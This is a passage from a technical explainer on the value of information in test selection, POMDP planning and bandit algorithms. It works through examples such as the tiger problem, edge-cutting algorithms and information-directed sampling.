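Actual performance can be far better. Al-Thani and colleagues tested the greedy policy on identifying a toxin by asking about symptoms, using a database of 415 toxins and 79 symptoms. They made five versions of the database by filling in unknown entries at random and removing duplicates, which left 395 to 405 toxins in each. In the first version, the greedy policy asked an average of 8.74 questions, which equals the minimum for any set of yes-or-no questions. In the other four, its average was at most 0.03% above the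 minimum. When they kept only 15 symptoms chosen at random, which made fewer even splits available, the greedy policy was still within 4% of the minimum.

Harris and Nagarajan (2024) describe the history of the general theorem behind these guarantees in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*. Golovin and Krause first claimed a factor of 1 + ln Q for reaching a target score Q, when scores are whole numbers. In 2017, other researchers found a flaw in the proof, and Golovin and Krause replaced the factor with its square, (1 + ln Q)². Al-Thani and colleagues then proved a factor of 4(1 + ln Q).

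Harris and Nagarajan show that the first two factors are both wrong, since they imply that greedy choice is optimal when Q = 1. In their counterexample, four hidden coins each land heads with probability 0.278, and the aim is to get one positive test result at the lowest average cost. Test a is positive if coin 1 or 2 landed heads, test b if coin 3 or 4 did, and test c if coin 1 or 3 did. These tests cost 1 each, and a fourth test, which is always positive, costs 3.6. Tests a, b and c are equally likely to be positive at first, so a greedy searcher may begin with c, which overlaps with both a and b. This costs 2.88 on average, against 2.50 for starting with a and then b. A small change to the prices makes greedy choice start with c every time. In larger examples found by computer, greedy choice costs 1.3 times as much as the best strategy.

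### Grouping hypotheses by the action they call for

A doctor who needs to choose a drug does not have to identify the patient's condition exactly. Golovin and colleagues therefore changed the score so that it depends on the decision but does not have complementary tests. Their algorithm, EC², is short for equivalence class edge cutting. It works as follows:

1. Group the hypotheses by the best action for each.
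2. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses in different groups. Give each edge a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
3. Run the test that cuts the most weight in expectation, divided by its cost. A result cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses that the edge joins.
4. Stop when no edges are left, because all the remaining hypotheses then call for the same action.

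Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely conditions. Conditions 1 and 2 call for drug X, and conditions 3 and 4 call for drug Y. The right drug is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Four edges of equal weight (1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4) connect the conditions that call for different drugs. The doctor can order three tests, which all cost the same.

| Test | Conditions it separates | MI with the best drug | One-step VoI | Edges cut on average |
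|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Comparison | 1 and 4 from 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Condition 1 | 1 from 2, 3 and 4 | 0.311 bits | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The marker test removes three edges whatever its result. If it leaves conditions 1 and 3, only the edge 1–3 remains, and if it leaves 2 and 4, only 2–4 remains. The comparison test then separates the two remaining conditions, so the doctor always knows the right drug after two tests.

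A doctor who chooses by MI with the best drug, or by one-step VoI, starts with the test for condition 1. A positive result, with probability 1/4, cuts all four edges and ends the testing. A negative result cuts only two edges and leaves conditions 2, 3 and 4. The doctor then needs one more test a third of the time and two more otherwise. The average is 2.25 tests, slightly worse than 2.

The example with 1,024 strains has the same structure on a larger scale. The marker test cuts about 75% of the edge weight and a strain test cuts only about 0.3% on average, so edge cutting identifies the strain in 11 tests instead of about 512. Edge cutting also solves the example where only one of 1,024 conditions needs a different drug, because every edge leads to that condition and testing for it cuts them all.

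Golovin and colleagues prove that the weight of the cut edges is adaptive submodular. They use the general theorem to derive that the average cost is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. The proof of that theorem is flawed, and the corrected theorem gives a factor of 4(1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)). This bound is loose. For the 2,048 combinations of strain and marker, it allows an average cost about 65 times the lowest possible.

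Grouping by best action assumes that each hypothesis has only one suitable action, but often several would work. For example, a robot can push a button without knowing exactly where it is, because pushing at a given point works for many positions. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) therefore describes each action by its decision region, the set of hypotheses for which the action works, and allows the regions to overlap. The doctor can stop testing when all the remaining hypotheses lie in one region.

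In the four-condition example, suppose that drug Y also works for condition 2. The test for condition 1 is then enough to choose a drug. If it is positive, the doctor gives X, and if it is negative, the doctor gives Y, which works for all three remaining conditions. A doctor who kept the original groups would continue testing after a negative result.

Edges between pairs are not enough when regions overlap. Suppose the doctor has ruled out condition 4, and that X works for conditions 1 and 2, Y for 2 and 3, and a third drug, Z, for 1 and 3. Any two conditions have a drug in common, so there are no edges to cut, but no drug works for all three. Javdani and colleagues replace edges with hyperedges, which join several hypotheses. Here one hyperedge joins conditions 1, 2 and 3, and ruling out any of them cuts it. They prove that if each hyperedge joins enough hypotheses, all the hyperedges are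 cut exactly when one action works for every remaining hypothesis. The number needed, k, depends on how much the regions overlap.

Their weight of cut hyperedges is also adaptive submodular, so choosing tests greedily has a similar guarantee. Javdani and colleagues state it as k ln(1/p_min) + 1, using the same flawed theorem, and the corrected bound is 4(1 + k ln(1/p_min)). More overlap can therefore weaken the guarantee, even though it makes the decision easier. More overlap also makes the score slower to compute, because the number of hyperedges grows quickly with k.

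### Noisy tests and the price of certainty

Test A is noisy, so its results never rule out either illness or health. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that with noise, some edges may remain even after every available test has been run. Golovin and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each complete set of test results as a hypothesis and grouping these sets by the action the doctor would take after seeing all the results.

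Suppose the doctor can run test A at most twice.

| Both results | Probability | P(ill) afterwards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, positive | 0.194 | 0.835 | Treat |
| Positive, negative | 0.146 | 0.123 | Do not treat |
| Negative, positive | 0.146 | 0.123 | Do not treat |
| Negative, negative | 0.514 | 0.004 | Do not treat |

Edges join the first row to each of the other three. A negative first result rules out the first row, which cuts every edge, so the doctor stops without treating. A positive first result leaves one edge, so the doctor runs the test again. This is the policy from the start of the section, and it gains the full 11.35 that two runs are worth while the doctor retests only the 34% of patients whose first result was positive. A doctor who chose by MI alone would also retest the others, gaining 0.048 bits from each.

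The number of possible sets of results doubles with each yes-or-no test, so Golovin and colleagues also give a faster approximation, EffECXtive. For a decision-maker who wants to name the most likely hypothesis, it scores a test by the expected rise in the sum of the hypotheses' squared probabilities. With two states, this is twice the expected fall in variance, so it ranks tests in the same order as the squared-error score. In the simulation with economic theories, EffECXtive identified the right theory significantly more often than MI when each theory's parameters were known. When the parameters were also uncertain, MI did slightly better.

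Edge cutting is designed to reach the action the doctor would take after running every test, at the lowest cost. It does not account for whether that much certainty is worth the cost. After a positive first result on A, the second run has a VoI of 5.44. If each run costs 6, which is more than that VoI, the doctor should treat at once, for a net value of 9.5 - 6 = 3.5 per patient. Edge cutting still requires the second run, which lowers the net value to 3.31.

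## How does the value of information enter planning when actions change the world?

Tests A, B and C leave the patient's health as it was. Many other actions change the world and inform the decision-maker at the same time. A doctor who starts a treatment and watches the fever learns about the illness while fighting it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot that discovers it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall. The standard model for such problems, which they brought from operations research into artificial intelligence, is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has these parts:

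- states of the world, which the agent cannot see
- actions, each with probabilities for the state that comes next
- observations, whose probabilities depend on the action and the new state
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- a discount factor γ, at most 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they are

In this model a medical test is an action that leaves the state alone and produces an informative observation.

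### The belief as the state

After each step the agent updates its belief in two stages. It first works out where the action has probably taken the world, then applies Bayes' rule to the observation. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares whose third square is the goal. The agent is equally likely to start in squares 1, 2 and 4, which look the same. Each attempt to move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west. If the agent tries once and does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and 4. If it tries again and still does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. Square 4 is now the most likely because an agent anywhere else would probably have reached the goal by now or be about to.

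The belief holds everything in the agent's past that helps to predict the future. An agent can therefore plan as if the belief were the state, and the best achievable total reward V(b) from a belief b satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = max over a of [ sum over s of b(s) × R(s, a) + γ × sum over o of P(o given b, a) × V(belief after a and o) ]

This equation extends the doctor's equation for sequences of tests to cover actions that change the state. It has no separate term for information, so an observation raises the right-hand side only if it leads to a better action later.

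*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) makes the VoI in the equation explicit by comparing two planners. A closed-loop planner solves the equation above. An open-loop planner carries forward only the predicted belief, as if it would never see another observation. The VoI is the closed-loop value minus the open-loop value, and it is never negative because V is convex in the belief, as in the doctor's problem.

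### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use a small game to explain how such plans behave. A tiger is behind one of two closed doors, and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

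With no information, opening a door has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 - 0.5 × 100 = -45. One sound raises the probability of choosing the right door to 0.85 and the expected reward to -6.5, so its VoI is 38.5 for an agent that has to open a door next. By the same calculation, a second sound has a VoI of 0, because the agent opens the same door if the sounds agree, and both doors have the same expected reward if they disagree.

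The Bellman equation also includes the value of what the agent can do after the second sound. Two sounds from the same side raise the probability of picking the safe door to 0.970, so opening that door is worth 6.68 on average. After two conflicting sounds, the agent can start again. The lead is how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. The table shows what the agent earns if it listens until the lead reaches a given size.

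| Lead before opening | Chance of the right door | Average number of sounds | Expected reward from one opening, less listening | Reward per step when the game restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | -45 | -45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | -7.5 | -3.75 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.68 | 3.99 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.24 | 5.16 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.70 | 4.19 | 0.63 |

In the tiger problem, an agent can listen for a tiger hidden behind one of two doors before it opens one. Its lead is how many more times it has heard the tiger behind one door than behind the other. An agent that will open only one door should wait for a lead of three. If the game restarts after a door is opened, listening also delays the next prize, and a lead of two is better. Kaelbling and colleagues' program also found this second plan, using discounted rewards. When they reduced the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the necessary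 lead rose to five.

An agent that could not hear would do best never to open a door, for an average reward of -1 per step, so hearing has a VoI of 2.08 per step. When the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, one more sound would still provide 0.05 bits about the tiger's location. The agent opens a door anyway, because the expected gain from that sound is less than the reward it would lose by waiting another step.

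### Why planners add information terms anyway

Solving the equation is hard because an agent with A actions and O observations has (A × O)^d possible histories after d steps, or about 60 million after ten steps in the tiger game. In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues judged that even their improved exact method became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

Planners therefore take shortcuts, some of which remove the VoI. Wei describes one that assumes the agent will see the true state from the next step on. Suppose the tiger game also has a free action, "wait". Under this assumption, listening and waiting lead to the same high expected future reward, but listening gives 1 less immediate reward, so the agent waits forever. Adding a reward for information can make it listen again.

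The other motive is that some tasks have no final decision to work back from. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, give the examples of patrolling or exploring an area, where the designers do not yet know what the robot will find or how anyone should react. An ordinary POMDP can't express "know where the object is" as a goal, because its rewards depend only on the state and the action. A robot might locate a hidden object without seeing it, by searching every place but one. Veiga and Renoux (2023), in *From Reactive to Active Sensing*, trace a family of extended models to this limitation.

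Araya-López and colleagues also raise an objection to their own proposal. One can argue that information is always a means to an end, so a properly defined problem would state that end and would be an ordinary POMDP. They reply that, in practice, designers often separate gathering information from using it. That seems fair for the patrol robot, but it doesn't justify the proposal when a designer knows the decision and finds it tedious to write down.

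### Paying for knowledge without losing the solution methods

Araya-López and colleagues replace R(s, a) with a reward that is a function of the belief. A typical choice is the maximum possible entropy minus the belief's entropy, which for two states is 1 bit minus the entropy. The doctor's prior of 0.2 would give a reward of 0.278 per step, and certainty would give 1.

Convexity keeps such a problem solvable. With ordinary rewards and a finite number of steps, V is the highest of a finite set of straight lines (planes, if there are more than two states), and the usual programs store those lines. A curved reward bends the lines, but Araya-López and colleagues prove that V stays convex if the reward is convex in the belief. One can then replace the reward with the highest of several of its tangents and run the usual programs with small changes, though they must store more lines. The entropy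 curve becomes infinitely steep near certainty, so Araya-López and colleagues needed an extra argument to bound the error there.

With tangents at beliefs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the approximate reward at a belief of 0.2 is 0.214, while the exact reward is 0.278. More tangents would reduce the error.

Each tangent also defines a reward that depends on the true state. The tangent at 0.1 gives 0.85 if the patient is well and -2.32 if the patient is ill. The tangent at 0.5 gives zero in both states, and the tangent at 0.9 swaps the two values of the first. The designer can therefore keep the model an ordinary POMDP and let the agent attach a guess to each action, where the guess selects one of these three rewards. The guess doesn't change the world, and its reward depends only on the state and the agent's choice. The expected reward of the best guess is exactly the tangent approximation.

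A simpler reward scheme is often enough. If a right guess earns 1, a wrong guess loses 3 and declining to guess earns 0, the agent will guess only when its belief in one state exceeds 0.75. A designer can set this threshold directly, without choosing a reward per bit of information. Araya-López and colleagues mention the same approach for diagnosis, where the agent is rewarded for a correct final guess.

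*Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* (2019) proves that, for any fixed plan, the convexity result also holds for teams of agents that each see part of the world. *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020) also covers problems of this kind. *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses the convexity of V to train neural networks on POMDPs.

Mutual information does not fit this scheme. Wei proves that the MI of the next observation is concave in the belief. For test A, it is zero when the doctor is sure, 0.2535 bits at a prior of 0.2 and 0.378 bits at 0.4. A per-step reward of this shape is highest when the agent is uncertain, which changes how the agent acts.

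### What an entropy reward does to behaviour

When the hidden variable doesn't change, the chain rule implies that the MI of successive tests, each measured given the earlier results, adds up to the total expected reduction in entropy. A doctor rewarded only for this reduction would try to become as certain as possible, regardless of how useful that certainty was.

It is possible to add such a payment without changing the best plan at all. Let Φ(b) be minus w times the entropy of the belief, with w a price per bit, and add to each step's reward

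γ × Φ(new belief) - Φ(old belief)

If V solves the original Bellman equation, then V - Φ solves the new one. For any Φ, the future bonuses cancel and leave the same -Φ(b) on every action, so the ranking of actions does not change. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) uses this device with a Φ that is linear in the belief to get bounds on the best plan that are quick to compute.

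If the problem ends, Φ must be zero at the end. With w = 1 and no discounting, a doctor who decides at once then collects a bonus of 0.722, the prior's entropy in bits. A doctor who runs test A first collects an average of 0.2535 for the test and 0.468 at the end, for the same total. Without the final bonus, rewarding information can lead to worse decisions. At 50 per bit, a doctor would give up 3 to run test A on a patient with a prior of 0.05, where the test provides 0.077 bits of information on average but has no VoI.

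A bonus that cannot change the best plan helps only a planner that would otherwise miss that plan. Take the tiger game with free waiting, and a program that looks one step ahead. Without a bonus the program waits forever, because waiting scores 0 and listening scores -1. Suppose we add the entropy bonus at 6 per bit, with a discount factor close enough to 1 not to affect the figures. Listening then scores -1 + 6 × 0.390 = 1.34 for the first sound and -1 + 6 × 0.209 = 0.26 for the second, so the program listens. Once one side leads by two sounds, opening the other door scores 6.68 - 6 × 0.805 = 1.85, where the subtracted term accounts for the uncertainty that the restart brings back, and the program opens it. The program now follows the best plan while looking only one step ahead. The bonus must be large enough, though, because at 4 per bit the program would stop listening after the first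 sound and wait.

Robot planners more often use a different formula, which subtracts w times the current entropy from the reward at every step. Lauri and colleagues adopt it, and *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2022) lists earlier planners that use it. This penalty does not cancel. In the original tiger game, it produces the behaviour in the second and third rows below. The last column counts only the game's own rewards.

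| Information reward | Best plan under that reward | Game reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | Open at a lead of two | 1.08 |
| -1 per bit of entropy, every step | Open at a lead of three | 0.98 |
| -4 per bit of entropy, every step | Never open a door | -1 |
| MI of each observation, and nothing else | Open at a lead of two, either door | -12.9 |

When information has a weight of 1, the agent is slightly too careful. At a weight of 4, it listens forever, because it would lose its knowledge of where the tiger is if it opened a door.

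The agent in the last row does the reverse. Once it has a fair idea where the tiger is, listening brings little more MI, so it opens a door to have the tiger moved and have something to learn again. It opens doors at the same moments as the best plan but has no reason to prefer either door. If it picks at random, it meets the tiger half the time.

The two rewards differ in how they treat the action that changed the state. Opening a door at a lead of two raises the entropy from 0.20 bits to 1. The bonus built from Φ subtracts those 0.80 bits from the agent's reward. MI does not, because it measures the fall in entropy from the belief *after* the state changes. When the state can change, the MI summed over all steps no longer equals the total fall in entropy, and an agent can collect MI without limit by repeatedly raising its uncertainty and then reducing it.

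A doctor rewarded for MI would have the same incentive. Suppose a patient can wait for test A in a separate room or in a crowded ward, where a well patient has a 25% chance of catching the illness. Waiting in the ward raises the probability of illness from 0.2 to 0.4, and the test's MI is 0.378 bits there, against 0.2535 in the separate room. The ward therefore scores higher on MI, although it leaves the doctor less certain after the test (0.593 bits of entropy instead of 0.468) and the patient more likely to be ill.

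Lauri and colleagues choose entropy over MI for a similar reason. Their robot can move fast or slowly, and moving fast leaves it less certain of its position. Its sensor then provides k bits either way. They conclude that MI is higher for the fast move, but by their own definition it is k bits for both, so it doesn't depend on the extra uncertainty. Their advice to use entropy still holds, and for most real sensors, as for test A in the ward, MI is higher when the belief is less certain.

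None of these rewards distinguish uncertainty that matters to the task from other uncertainty. *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects* therefore replaces the entropy of the whole belief with a measure of task-relevant uncertainty.

### Active inference

One school of thought makes the information term a principle. Active inference, a theory of behaviour that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, holds that agents act so as to minimise a quantity named expected free energy. In its most common form,

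expected free energy = - (expected log preference for the observations) - (expected KL divergence of the new belief from the predicted one)

The preference is a probability distribution that gives high probability to what the agent wants to observe, so its logarithm acts as a reward. The second term is the MI between the next observation and the state. Minimising the whole expression means maximising reward plus MI.

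Wei reports three arguments that proponents make for the MI term. The formula measures goals and knowledge in the same units, so no one has to invent a rule for trading them off. It also follows from a general principle about living systems, though one derivation needs an assumption about the environment that nobody has shown to hold in practice. In experiments, agents with the MI term explore in an orderly way, cover more ground and often do better at the task. Wei disagrees with the suggestion that ordinary planning neglects information, arguing that the solution of the Bellman equation already explores as much as it should.

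In the basic theory, the agent scores fixed sequences of actions and carries forward only the predicted belief. This is open-loop planning, in which observations have no value. In Wei's analysis, the MI term stands in for the missing VoI. Wei's main theorem gives upper limits on how much reward two agents lose compared with the best plan. Both agents plan open-loop and update their beliefs as they go, but one uses the task reward alone and the other adds the MI term. The second agent's limit is lower by an amount proportional to the MI that the best plan collects.

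This is weaker support than it sounds, because a lower upper bound on the loss does not prove a lower loss. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards of up to 10, the reduction is only about half a percent of the term that Wei subtracts it from. The theorem also assumes that every step the agents take has an MI of at least 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, which requires at least eight possible states and a world that keeps changing so that there is always more to learn. In the tiger game, no sound provides more than 0.39 bits. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many practical problems the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, in which case the three plans hardly differ.

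Measuring preferences and information in the same unit also doesn't settle how much a bit is worth. Multiplying the utilities of 75 and -25 by ten makes no difference to a doctor who maximises expected utility, but under expected free energy it cuts the relative weight of the MI term to a tenth. As Wei points out, the scale of the preferences implicitly sets the value of a bit, and someone has to choose that scale. No single value per bit would make MI match the VoI for all three tests, because a bit would have to be worth 37.5 from test A, 27.9 from test B and nothing from test C.

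Friston and colleagues later introduced a "sophisticated" version, in which the agent plans with the beliefs that future observations would produce. The reward part then matches the Bellman equation exactly and already contains the VoI. Adding the MI term therefore counts information twice, and Wei says this may leave the agent "distracted" from the task. Wei proposes making the rewards large enough to outweigh the MI term. In the limit, that term vanishes and the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP.

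### Observing only where it pays

A planner can also use VoI to decide where to focus its computation. Most of the work in planning comes from working out a separate future for every possible observation, so where the VoI is low, the planner can save work by working out only one (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026, *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*).

Their planner, VOIMCP, builds on a standard method that simulates many possible futures and grows a tree of them. It works as follows:

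1. Make two copies of every action. The closed-loop copy leads to a separate branch for each observation, and the open-loop copy leads to a single branch that ignores them.
2. During the search, mark down the estimated value of each closed-loop copy by a small fraction κ.
3. Simulate whichever copy then looks best, allowing for how little the search has tried it.

The search therefore uses observations only where doing so raises the value by more than the fraction κ. The agent still updates its belief after every real observation, so the only observations it ignores are simulated ones.

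Laouar and colleagues prove that the loss from ignoring observations in this way is at most proportional to κ. This bound is loose, because with a discount factor of 0.95 and a long horizon, it is eight times the largest single reward even when κ is only 0.02. They also prove that if κ shrinks at a suitable rate during the search, the estimated value converges to that of the best plan.

They tested the planner on three problems with many possible observations: following a moving target on a grid, collecting good rocks with a noisy sensor, and tagging a moving opponent with a robot whose range sensors have about 1.5 million possible readings. Each planner could simulate 100 to 1,000 futures per decision, and they averaged results over 1,000 runs. VOIMCP had the highest mean reward on all three problems. Its search trees were deeper and had fewer branches than those of the rival planners that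 follow observations, so it searched further ahead with the same number of simulations. A version that shrank κ during the search did up to 2.5%, 4.1% and 3.4% better than VOIMCP on the three problems, respectively.

The planner with an information bonus did worst on all three. On two of them it lost even to a planner that ignored every imagined observation. Laouar and colleagues infer that entropy is a poor proxy for VoI, but their result is weaker evidence about MI than it might seem. The bonus rewards the entropy of the *observation*, which is high for a sensor that produces pure noise, whereas MI subtracts the entropy due to noise. They also tuned the exploration setting of VOIMCP and the standard planner, but took the bonus planner's settings from its designers.

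They expect their method to struggle where information is very valuable but a short search does not detect that value, because the search may then keep choosing the copies that ignore observations. Test C, which is worth nothing until the doctor repeats it, is an example.

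## What does information about the best action do for an agent that earns while it learns?

In the tiger game, the agent can accept a penalty to listen before it opens a door. But a clinic can learn how well a new drug works only by giving it to patients, whose health depends on the result. Each treatment therefore produces both an outcome and information. Statisticians call a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs a bandit problem, after the slot machines that gamblers call one-armed bandits.

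The usual score in a bandit problem is regret, the total opportunity loss over all rounds. The opportunity loss of a choice is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best option's.

Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients one after another for the same illness. The old drug cures half of them. The new drug cures either 75% or 25%, and the probability that it cures 75% is 0.2. One cure with the new drug raises that probability to 0.429, but the drug's expected cure rate is then 46%, still below the old drug's 50%. A single trial therefore has a one-step VoI of zero, like test C. A clinic that chose by current payoff and one-step VoI would never try the new drug, and would lose an expected 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 cures per patient, or 50 in total. A clinic that maximised MI would give every patient the new drug, because only that drug provides any information, and would lose an expected 0.8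 × 0.25 = 0.2 cures per patient, or 200 in total.

### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a rule that weighs the two quantities against each other in every round. The agent may choose at random among its options, with any probabilities it likes. For each such mixture, the information ratio is

ratio = (expected regret this round)² / (MI between this round's result and which option is best)

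and the agent uses the mixture with the lowest ratio. At the clinic's starting belief, the candidates include these:

| Probability of giving the new drug | Expected regret | MI in bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.261 |
| 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.123 | 0.326 |

Giving the new drug to a third of patients minimizes the ratio. If the new drug is better with probability p, the best mixture gives it to each patient with probability p/(1 - 2p) when p is below 1/3, and to every patient when p is higher. Russo and Van Roy prove that no problem requires a mixture of more than two options.

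The mixing is necessary because, if the clinic's choice depends only on its current belief and involves no chance, regret grows in proportion to the number of patients for at least one prior. If the clinic gives the old drug at some belief, it learns nothing, so its belief doesn't change and it gives the old drug forever. If it gives the new drug at every belief, it continues to do so even when that drug is worse. Squaring the regret also matters, because regret divided by MI without the square is always lowest for the new drug alone, since the old drug provides no information.

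### From the ratio to a limit on regret

The definition gives the regret of one round as the square root of the ratio times the square root of the MI. Suppose that the ratio never exceeds λ, and let H be the entropy of the agent's initial belief about which option is best. Over T rounds,

total regret = sum over t of √(ratio t) × √(MI t)

≤ √(sum of the ratios) × √(sum of the MIs)

≤ √(λT) × √H

The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The third follows from the chain rule, by which the MIs of successive results add up to at most H. All these quantities are averages over the possible histories.

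total regret ≤ √(λ × H × T)

The proof works for any method of choosing, so any method that keeps the ratio low has a low bound on its regret. At the clinic, the lowest available ratio never exceeds 0.316 per bit and H is 0.722 bits. Always choosing the lowest ratio therefore limits regret over 1,000 patients to √(0.316 × 0.722 × 1,000) ≈ 15 cures, compared with 50 and 200 for the two clinics above.

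Russo and Van Roy's *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) bounds the ratio for whole classes of problems. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, picks each option with the probability that it is best, as in the second row of the table above. Any bound on its ratio also holds for the lowest ratio. The bounds assume payoffs that vary by at most 1 and measure MI in nats. The last column applies them to 1,000 rounds and ten options that are equally likely to be best.

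| What one result reveals | Bound on the ratio | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly nothing about the other options (K options) | K/2 | 107 |
| Payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights | d/2 | 59 if d = 3 |
| What every option would have paid | 1/2 | 34 |

The last bound restates the earlier limit VoI ≤ Lmax × √(MI / 2). The regret of the option that looks best now equals the value of being told which option really is best. With Lmax = 1, that value is at most √(MI / 2), where MI is the mutual information between the best option's identity and the next outcomes. MI is symmetric, so it also measures how much those outcomes reveal about the best option.

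For K options, the proof uses the gap between each option's expected payoff and its expected payoff given that it is the best. Thompson sampling's regret is the average of these gaps, weighted by each option's probability of being best. Pinsker's inequality makes the MI at least twice a weighted sum of the squared gaps, and Cauchy–Schwarz makes the squared regret at most K times the same sum. The ratio of squared regret to MI is therefore at most K/2.

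An agent that collects its payoff only at the end can drop the regret from its rule and choose by MI alone. Russo and Van Roy prove that its final pick falls short of the best option by at most √(λ × H / T) on average. With ten independent options and 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.107.

### An option that never pays best

Russo and Van Roy designed an example in which one option is worth taking mostly for what it reveals. In medical terms, suppose an outbreak has one of K equally likely strains, numbered 1 to K, and each of K drugs cures a different strain. A cure gives a reward of 1, and a useless drug gives 0. Another drug gives partial relief, with a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the strain. Its reward is never the highest available, but using it once identifies the strain.

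Thompson sampling never picks the partial drug, because its probability of being best is zero. Optimistic rules, which pick the option with the highest payoff that the evidence makes plausible, never pick it either. Both methods try the other drugs one by one, failing 7.5 times on average with 16 strains, and this number grows in proportion to K. Information-directed sampling starts with the partial drug because it has the lowest ratio in the first round. The regret is 0.89 in that round and zero afterwards.

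With four or more strains, though, the partial drug also has the highest expected payoff in the first round, so a clinic with no interest in learning would choose it too. The example separates the methods more clearly if partial relief is worth only 1/(100θ). That clinic would then skip the partial drug, even though the drug still has the lowest ratio. Compared with the best drug, the partial drug loses 0.998 in expected payoff in the first round and nothing later.

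In another of their examples, the agent can split its stake equally among several options, only one of which pays. If 16 candidates remain, every split among them has the same expected payoff of 1/16. Thompson sampling and optimistic rules back one candidate at a time, because only an undivided stake can be the best choice. The lowest ratio comes from backing half of the candidates, which rules out half of them whatever happens. This finds the right one in four rounds, with an average regret of 3.06, compared with 7.5 for backing one at a time. Adding a safe option that always pays 1/2 does not change this. But a rule based on one-step VoI then backs single candidates, because only a win on a single candidate could immediately make an uncertain option look better than the safe one.

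Hao, Lattimore and Deng's *Information Directed Sampling for Sparse Linear Bandits* (2021) shows that the problem also arises outside puzzles. When payoffs depend on a few of many features and data are scarce, achieving the best possible regret sometimes requires choosing options already known to be inferior, which optimistic rules never do.

### Simulations on ordinary bandits

Russo and Van Roy also ran simulations on problems where the established methods do well. In the first, ten options had success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each run lasted 1,000 rounds. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 409. The table shows the average regret of a version of information-directed sampling that replaces MI with a simpler quantity, the variance of an option's expected payoff across the possibilities for which option is best. Exact information-directed sampling, which uses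 MI, had a similar regret of 18.0 on the first problem.

| Method | Ten options, success or failure | Ten options, normally distributed payoffs | 30 options, five shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed (variance version) | 18.1 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Optimistic rule based on the posterior | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| One-step VoI | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
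| VoI of repeating one option many times | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

The two VoI methods had an advantage because they were given the number of rounds remaining. The one-step method was erratic. In the first problem, its regret was below 0.7 in the best tenth of runs and above 159 in the worst tenth. As in test C, counting repeated trials corrects most of the problems caused by one-step VoI. Information-directed sampling also had some bad runs. With normally distributed payoffs, its regret exceeded 158 in the worst 5% of runs, compared with 127 for Thompson sampling.

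### Which information to pay for

The ratio counts only information about which option is best. Russo and Van Roy show why with the example of a shop that can display any selection of its products. The customer picks a favourite from the display, and the shop earns 1 if it is the customer's overall favourite, 1/2 if it is the second favourite, and so on. Displaying everything always earns the most, so the shop has nothing to learn about which display is best. Suppose a designer adds a reward of 0.1 per bit of information about the customer's whole ranking, and the shop has 65 products. After one full display, the shop knows the favourite. Hiding it would identify the second favourite among the other 64 products, giving 6 bits of information. The total reward would be 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.1, against 1 for displaying everything again, so the shop hides the customer's favourite.

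In a single decision, a valuable test can provide no information about the best action, as with the coloured test for drugs X and Y. The ratio bound limits this problem in a bandit. If no option provided any information about which is best, the bound would require the lowest regret to be zero. The agent sees its own payoffs, and those payoffs distinguish the options whenever a mistake would lower its expected payoff.

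A different difficulty is that the best option may take too long to find. Thompson sampling keeps trying untested options, which wastes most of its time when there are thousands. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent pick an easier target, using the rate-distortion trade-off between bits and losses. In each round, the agent looks for the target option that minimises

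bits needed to identify the target + β × (expected squared shortfall from the best option)

The designer sets only β. The agent draws a sample of possible worlds from its posterior, computes how likely each option is to be the target in each world, picks one of the worlds at random, and chooses an option with that world's probabilities. A very large β gives Thompson sampling, and a β near zero gives random choice.

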